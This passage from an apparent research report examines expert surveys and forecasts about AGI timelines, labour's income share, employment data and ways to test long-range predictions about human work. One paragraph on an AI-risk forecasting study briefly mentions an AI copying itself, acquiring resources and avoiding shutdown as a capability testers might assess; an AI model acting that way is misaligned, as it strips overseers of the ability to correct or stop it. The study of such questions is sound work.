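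Economists expected labour's share of income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% with rapid progress. Workers as a group could still be much better off. If the economy grew by 3.4% a year for 25 years, it would be 2.3 times as large, and workers' 45% share would be worth almost 90% more than they receive now. Economists also expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% with rapid progress, much as Imas would predict. The public expected them to shrink to 42%.

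Few participants thought any of this would make people much happier. Americans rated their lives at 6.7 out of 10 in 2024, and economists expected 6.5 in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly.

#### How much they disagree

There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution for labor force participation in 2050 ran from about 45% to 65%. That range extends from tens of millions of people leaving the workforce to more people working than today.

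Forecasts of growth also varied widely. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% a year for the late 2040s, and the typical AI specialist gave 2.3% to 9.3%. If growth were 8.5% a year, labour's share could fall to 1% in fifty years without total wages falling. That rate is within the AI specialists' range but above the economists'.

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about how good AI will become, not about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. A rough calculation shows why. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If participation would be 55% with rapid progress and about 58.8% without it, moving from the lower probability to the higher one changes the expected rate by only

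(0.20 − 0.067) × (58.8 − 55.0) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

This is tiny compared with the 20-point range for the rapid scenario alone.

But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 might still disagree about what it will be able to do in 2045, and their different forecasts for 2050 would then look like a disagreement about economics. Cunningham could therefore be right about the longer term.

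The experts who took part may also be unusual. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866, and 147 finished, about 3%. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for interest in AI.

The economists' reasons are more useful than their median forecasts for thinking about the longer term. Many expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. That is a good reason to expect modest changes by 2050, but a weaker reason to expect them fifty years after AGI, because even a forty-year delay would be over by then.

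### When might AI outperform top professionals?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive, and it published the answers in June. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for AGI:

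- A commercially available system outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

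It is easy to misread these dates as saying that experts see even odds of AGI by 2050. The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. If the fifty years started then, they would end after 2100.

The institute's definition is also narrower than Restrepo's, because it leaves out plumbing, nursing and all other mainly physical work. An AI that cost five times as much as a lawyer would still qualify as AGI, although most firms would have good reason to keep the lawyer. So even if the panel agreed in 2050 that AGI had arrived, people might still have plenty of paid work.

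### How wording can move a date by decades

The best evidence that wording matters comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked about human-level AI in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
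- Full automation of labour: for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The dates by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of these two milestones were 69 years apart, even though the two sound almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. In both cases the researchers told people to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

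| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. People who got the question about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" did not. They may also have thought more about physical work. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue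 without major disruption.

Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of AGI forecasts for RAND, when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", a condition the question ruled out. Language models drafted most of the review and human researchers checked it, so the mistake is evidently easy to make.

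#### Years or probabilities

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. They gave the other half specific years and asked how likely the event was by each one. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The researchers gave the two groups equal weight when combining them because they didn't know which was more accurate.

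Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the original survey answers. When respondents estimated the chance of full automation of labour within fifty years, the median answer was 10%. But for dates such as 2080 and 2100, many people gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%.

An average hides this kind of split. If half of a group gives an event a 2% chance and the other half gives it 98%, the average is 50%, which nobody in the group believes. Adamczewski prefers to report a range of dates and show how much individuals disagree. He combines the questions about tasks and occupations, uses medians instead of averages, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

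In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found another large effect of definitions. The median respondent saw even odds that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people were paid for, but expected 99% to take 50 years.

Grace ran an almost identical survey of AI researchers in 2024, but in October 2025 her *FAQ* for AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey therefore remains the latest large one to compare the two wordings.

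#### Predicting a vote

Forecasters can also go wrong when the question is about what a panel will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, which presented results from the panel's earlier rounds, after critics pointed out an error of this kind. Suppose everyone expects 25% of a panel to say AI progress was rapid and 75% to say it was slower. If they are confident of that split, they see almost no chance that a majority will call progress rapid, so the 25% is not the probability they give to rapid progress.

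### What 530 people expected of 2069

In 2018 the Pew Research Center and Elon University invited technology experts to describe digital life fifty years ahead, and 530 replied. *Experts Optimistic About the Next 50 Years of Digital Life* (Stansberry, Anderson and Rainie, 2019) reports that 72% expected people's lives to change for the better, 25% for the worse, and 3% not much either way.

The sample was not random, and Stansberry and colleagues say the percentages apply only to the people who answered. Respondents included internet pioneers, developers, business leaders and activists. Many had spent their careers building or promoting digital technology, which may have made them more hopeful than other experts.

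The 72% also doesn't measure how many expected people to stay useful. One hopeful theme in the replies was that AI would take over repetitive, dangerous and tiring work and leave people more leisure. Someone who expected most jobs to disappear could therefore count as an optimist. Lindsey Andersen, then a graduate student at Princeton, thought the benefits of technology would outweigh the losses, but expected those losses to include "jobs, autonomy and even freedom".

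Others expected work to change rather than vanish. Randy Marchany, who ran information security at Virginia Tech, compared the coming disruption to earlier industrial revolutions, in which old jobs disappeared and workers had to learn new technology. Pessimists commonly feared that a privileged few would keep most of the economic benefits. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson rejected the choice between good and bad outcomes because he thought the result would depend on what people decided to do.

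The question didn't mention AGI, so respondents were probably imagining very different machines. It also didn't define "better", so nobody will be able to score the answers in 2069. Pew's 2014 question about jobs at least had a measurable subject and a date.

Elon University has since asked experts about being human in 2035, in a 2025 report, and about resilience in the age of AI, in a 2026 report. These samples aren't random either, so we can't infer from their percentages what experts in general believe. Reports like these are most useful as collections of arguments and possibilities that a survey with fixed answers would miss.

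### What can agreement among experts show?

Nobody has scored these people's forecasts about human work after AGI, because AGI hasn't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no resolved forecasts to show whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable. They still find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI.

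Agreement between surveys and prediction markets would be strong evidence if the methods were independent, but they probably aren't. The people who answer surveys and trade on prediction markets read about the same new models and trends in compute. If they have all overlooked something, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

Asking more people doesn't remove a shared error. Let s be the typical error of one forecaster, n the number of forecasters, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If everyone is equally accurate, the typical error of the average is

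s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 forecasters were each typically wrong by 20 years and their errors were unrelated, their average would typically be wrong by only about 2 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be wrong by about 14 years, and asking 2,778 people instead of 100 would make almost no difference.

If one economist is sure that participation will be near 45% in 2050 and another is sure that it will be near 65%, at least one of them is badly wrong. When experts with similar training and information differ this much, expertise clearly isn't enough to get the answer right. The range of their forecasts shows only the minimum uncertainty, because the true figure could fall outside it.

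In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for several tests related to AI research were mostly accurate a year ahead. Half of these forecasters also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success over one year is some reason to take their forecasts for the next few years seriously, but accuracy generally falls over longer periods, and test scores are much easier to predict than labour markets.

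A forecast from Grace's 2023 survey was much less accurate. AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, 27 years after the survey. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, after about three years. A single milestone can't show that the other dates were too late, and the researchers' date for a robot that can wire a new house, 2040, is still ahead. But the researchers were forecasting progress in their own field. They have no special knowledge of how employers, voters and customers would respond to AGI, so we should trust their forecasts about human work even less.

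## What evidence could settle part of the question sooner?

Some of the arguments about whether people will be needed, paid, wanted or in power lead to different predictions about the next ten years, which researchers could check long before 2080. Employment figures, which get the most attention, are a poor test because both optimists and pessimists expect most people to have jobs for now.

### What the job figures show in late 2026

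Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because fewer people were looking for work. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the figures "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while another called them "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring.

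It isn't even clear whether pay is rising faster than prices. Hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while prices grew by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows hourly compensation rising by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. That measure includes employers' contributions to benefits and covers a slightly earlier period.

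Economists at Goldman Sachs have tried to count the jobs lost to AI. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers usually lay off well over a million people. The count misses jobs lost when firms stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that every company his team examined was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI.

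The monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May, and only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's normal trend would suggest. Most of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

AI may be affecting young workers first. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that estimated employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. This figure is more informative than the national total, but it still concerns AI that can do only part of most jobs.

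#### The labour share was already falling

Labour's share of income in American businesses outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall therefore happened before modern AI existed, so the record low does not by itself show that the decline Restrepo's model predicts has begun.

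Imas told Patel about research that found no long-term fall in workers' share of income once the accounting rules were kept the same. The share's level also depends on the measure. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy.

AI has had little time to change these figures. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of American workplaces use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. A business counts as a user if it uses AI for any function, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does there.

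#### Why job losses could come late

Even if AI could already replace many workers, employers might wait to lay them off. Goldman expects AI to displace one worker in 11, but Lichtenberg reports that companies have historically saved such layoffs for recessions (*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Low layoff figures during an expansion would then understate how many workers AI could replace.

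Job losses can also be too slow to show up in unemployment. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators, whose jobs took about 20 years to disappear after machines could do them. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that women who were already operators when their exchange went automatic were less likely to be working ten years later, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid ones. But young women entering the labour market found other work, such as secretarial jobs, so their employment did not fall. The national unemployment rate would not have shown most of what happened to the operators.

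### How much should high employment change our minds?

Suppose someone is undecided between two views. On one, people keep a lasting role in the economy (L). On the other, they keep it until machines pass some threshold and then lose it (T). Let E mean that employment is still high in 2030. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of L after seeing E:

P(L | E) = P(L) × P(E | L) / [P(L) × P(E | L) + P(T) × P(E | T)]

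For illustration, suppose high employment in 2030 has a probability of 0.95 if people have a lasting role. It might have a probability of 0.80 on the threshold view, because machines may not have reached the threshold by then. Starting from 50% for each view, high employment raises the probability of a lasting role to only

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

A collapse in employment would be much stronger evidence. It has a probability of 0.05 on the first view and 0.20 on the second, so it would lower the probability of a lasting role to

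(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 20%

Each good jobs report should therefore raise an optimist's confidence only a little, but one terrible year could lower it a lot. The cause of the collapse would matter too. If a financial crisis unrelated to AI added 10 percentage points to the chance of a collapse on both views, those chances would be 0.15 and 0.30, and a collapse would lower the probability of a lasting role only to 33%.

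An indicator is more useful if its probability differs greatly between the two views. If a result had a 60% chance on the lasting-role view and a 20% chance on the threshold view, seeing it would raise the probability of a lasting role from 50% to 75%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 33%. On average, checking this indicator would change the forecaster's estimate by 20 percentage points, compared with only 7.5 for checking employment in 2030.

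### Four better indicators

The arguments for and against a lasting role disagree more sharply about the following four things.

| Indicator | Result that favours a lasting role | Result that favours decline | Existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-provided services | People buy as many hours, at similar pay, after equally good AI services become cheap | Hours or pay fall as AI services improve | Spending and wages, but not what customers would pay to keep a person |
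| Human review of AI decisions | Review keeps improving results as AI improves | Reviewers stop helping or make results worse | Many experiments, but fewer from real workplaces |
| Wages where automation is complete | Pay stays high because compute has better uses | Pay falls with the cost of running the machines | Wages by occupation, but few clear cases of complete automation |
| Government response to citizens | Public opinion matters as much after taxes on work shrink | Governments take less notice of the public | Good tax data, but disputed measures of influence |

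#### Human-provided services

Ordinary employment data can't test Imas's claim that the relational sector will keep people in work. In November, American health care gained 17,000 jobs while leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, although both involve a lot of human contact. Statisticians record what parents spend on tutors, but not whether the parents turned down a cheaper AI that taught just as well.

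Researchers could test whether families still buy human tutoring when an AI tutor produces equally good exam results. They would give randomly chosen families free access to the AI tutor, count the hours of human tutoring those families buy over several years, and repeat the experiment as the AI improved. They would need to count hours as well as total spending, because spending could rise even if a few expensive tutors kept their jobs and the rest lost theirs.

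Such an experiment still couldn't test part of Trammell's argument. He expects people to spend their money on new machine-made products, and nobody can offer families a product that does not exist yet. Imas also complains that the main American database of what each job involves is outdated and of poor quality, which makes it hard to see which tasks people are keeping.

#### Human review of AI decisions

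Experiments comparing human-AI teams with AI alone provide the best existing data, and the teams have mostly done worse. For a stronger test, researchers could give each new generation of AI the same tasks, with and without a human reviewer, and track whether the reviewer's contribution shrinks. They should weight mistakes by the harm caused.

Such tests could refute Narayanan's claim that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work where mistakes have serious consequences, or run without human supervision. His team measures whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, know when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can repair. If several hospitals let a general-purpose agent adjust patients' medicines, and serious errors were rarer without human review than with it, that would be strong evidence against supervision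 as a lasting source of work.

If reliability kept improving slowly while accuracy rose quickly, his case for supervision would look stronger, but only until a break with past trends, such as AI designing its successors without people.

#### Wages where automation is complete

Smith's argument about scarce compute and Restrepo's ceiling on wages can be tested only where machines can do the whole job, but Trammell told Patel that in one sense nobody has yet completely automated anything. A factory may use robots to assemble a phone, but people still mine the metals, design the chips and repair the robots.

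Economists can add up the payments to workers and to owners of capital along the whole supply chain. By this measure, capital's share in American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50%. If capital's share for some product approached 100%, people would no longer be needed to make it. This would be a clearer warning of a threshold than the national labour share, which mixes automated products with everything else.

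Translation is the closest we have to an early test. Narayanan says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that translators' employment grew more slowly in the parts of the United States that used Google Translate more. Both findings can be true, because growing demand for translation can offset machine translation's effect on employment. Neither shows what translators would earn if no customer needed a human to check the result.

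The price of compute is easier to track. Patel notes that an H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. This supports Smith's claim that better AI makes compute more valuable, but the higher price could also reflect a temporary chip shortage. If rents fell as chip factories caught up with demand, while AI took over more work, the most that humans could earn would fall too.

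#### Governments and taxes on work

According to the argument for gradual disempowerment, as governments come to depend less on taxing people, they will take less notice of them. American payroll taxes now supply about a third of federal revenue, and individual income taxes, which fall mostly on wages, supply about half. A large shift away from these taxes would be easy to see.

Responsiveness is harder to measure. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared survey answers with government policy on 1,779 questions and found that ordinary citizens had almost no influence of their own after accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence difficult to separate.

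Researchers could repeat this kind of study in many countries and see whether citizens' influence on government falls where taxes on work supply a shrinking share of revenue. Ireland might be an early case, because corporation tax, much of it from foreign technology and drug companies, supplied more than a quarter of its tax revenue in 2023. If Irish governments remained as responsive as similar ones elsewhere, that would be evidence against the pessimists, though only mild evidence, because Ireland still needs its workers.

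A rapid loss of jobs might also provoke a stronger response than a slow one. Imas told Patel that even a rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency if it happened fast. He cited the Covid pandemic as evidence that governments can spend quickly in an emergency. People who drifted into worse jobs over 20 years might get no help. A generous response to a sudden crisis would therefore not show that a government would protect people from gradual losses.

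### Learning from questions that resolve late

Indicators are useful only if people say beforehand what they would conclude from them. A conditional forecast does this by giving one probability for a distant outcome if an earlier event happens and another if it doesn't. For example, someone might forecast a 60% chance that most people will earn a living fifty years after AGI if human tutors keep their customers until 2035, and a 35% chance if they don't. A short-range forecast about tutors can then be used to estimate the distant outcome.

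However, nobody can check the 60% and the 35% in 2035. People would know by then only whether tutors had kept their customers, and the forecasters might have misjudged how much this mattered.

#### The disagreement over AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach on a different question, the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. The median worried participant put the risk at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

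Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The groups disagreed far less about the next thousand years. Sceptics saw a 30% chance, and worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

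This result suggests that a few years of evidence may not settle what happens to human roles. The participants disagreed mostly about how the world works, including how quickly it can change. But the study was small, and it asked about a catastrophe that might come without much warning. Wages and spending should provide more evidence about human roles as they change.

Better forecasting questions might help. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the institute interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about which earlier events would most change their view of AI risk. They collected 75 questions and linked them into branching chains. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view. By those estimates, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting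 websites. The superforecasters were predicting their own reactions, so we can't tell from the study whether those reactions would be correct.

#### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to forecast carefully when nobody will know the answer for decades. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and the organisers score each person on how closely they predict the other group's median. Someone who says 40% when the other group's median is 30% gets a penalty of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. If everyone expects the other group to be careful and honest, each forecaster's best strategy is to look for the right answer.

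Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions that would soon have answers. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on actual outcomes. But the method can't correct a mistake both groups share, and it can discourage original thinking. A robotics engineer who believes machines have a 60% chance of replacing most plumbers by 2045, but expects the other group to say 20%, will score better by saying 20%.

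In 2022, the institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people argued for months about threats to humanity. At the end, AI experts still gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

By 2025 the institute could score some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship to how much long-term risk they saw, so the scores didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

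#### Bets agreed in advance

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought make "reputational bets". Before the evidence arrives, each side states how likely a result is if its view is right, and how much that result should change its mind. The loser mainly loses credibility. Both sides must also word the question so clearly that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what they meant.

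An optimist and a pessimist about human services might agree on a city where AI tutors already match human ones. The bet could be whether families there buy at least 80% as many hours of human tutoring in 2033 as in 2028, with tutors' pay keeping up with inflation. If the optimist gives this a 70% chance and the pessimist gives it 30%, a "yes" favours the optimist by

0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 to 1

A neutral observer who gave the optimist's view of tutoring a 50% chance of being right would raise that to 70%. They should change their estimate of whether people would keep paid work after AGI by less, because tutoring is only one service.

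Tetlock and colleagues would also keep a public scorecard, named after the philosopher Imre Lakatos, to encourage the losers to honour their bets. Lakatos distinguished theories that successfully predict new facts from theories whose supporters keep adding excuses. A scorecard would be especially useful here because a pessimist whose forecast fails can say that machines haven't reached the threshold, and an optimist can blame a recession. To limit such excuses, the two sides could write into the bet which test an AI must pass to count as having reached the threshold, and how deep a recession must be to cancel the bet.
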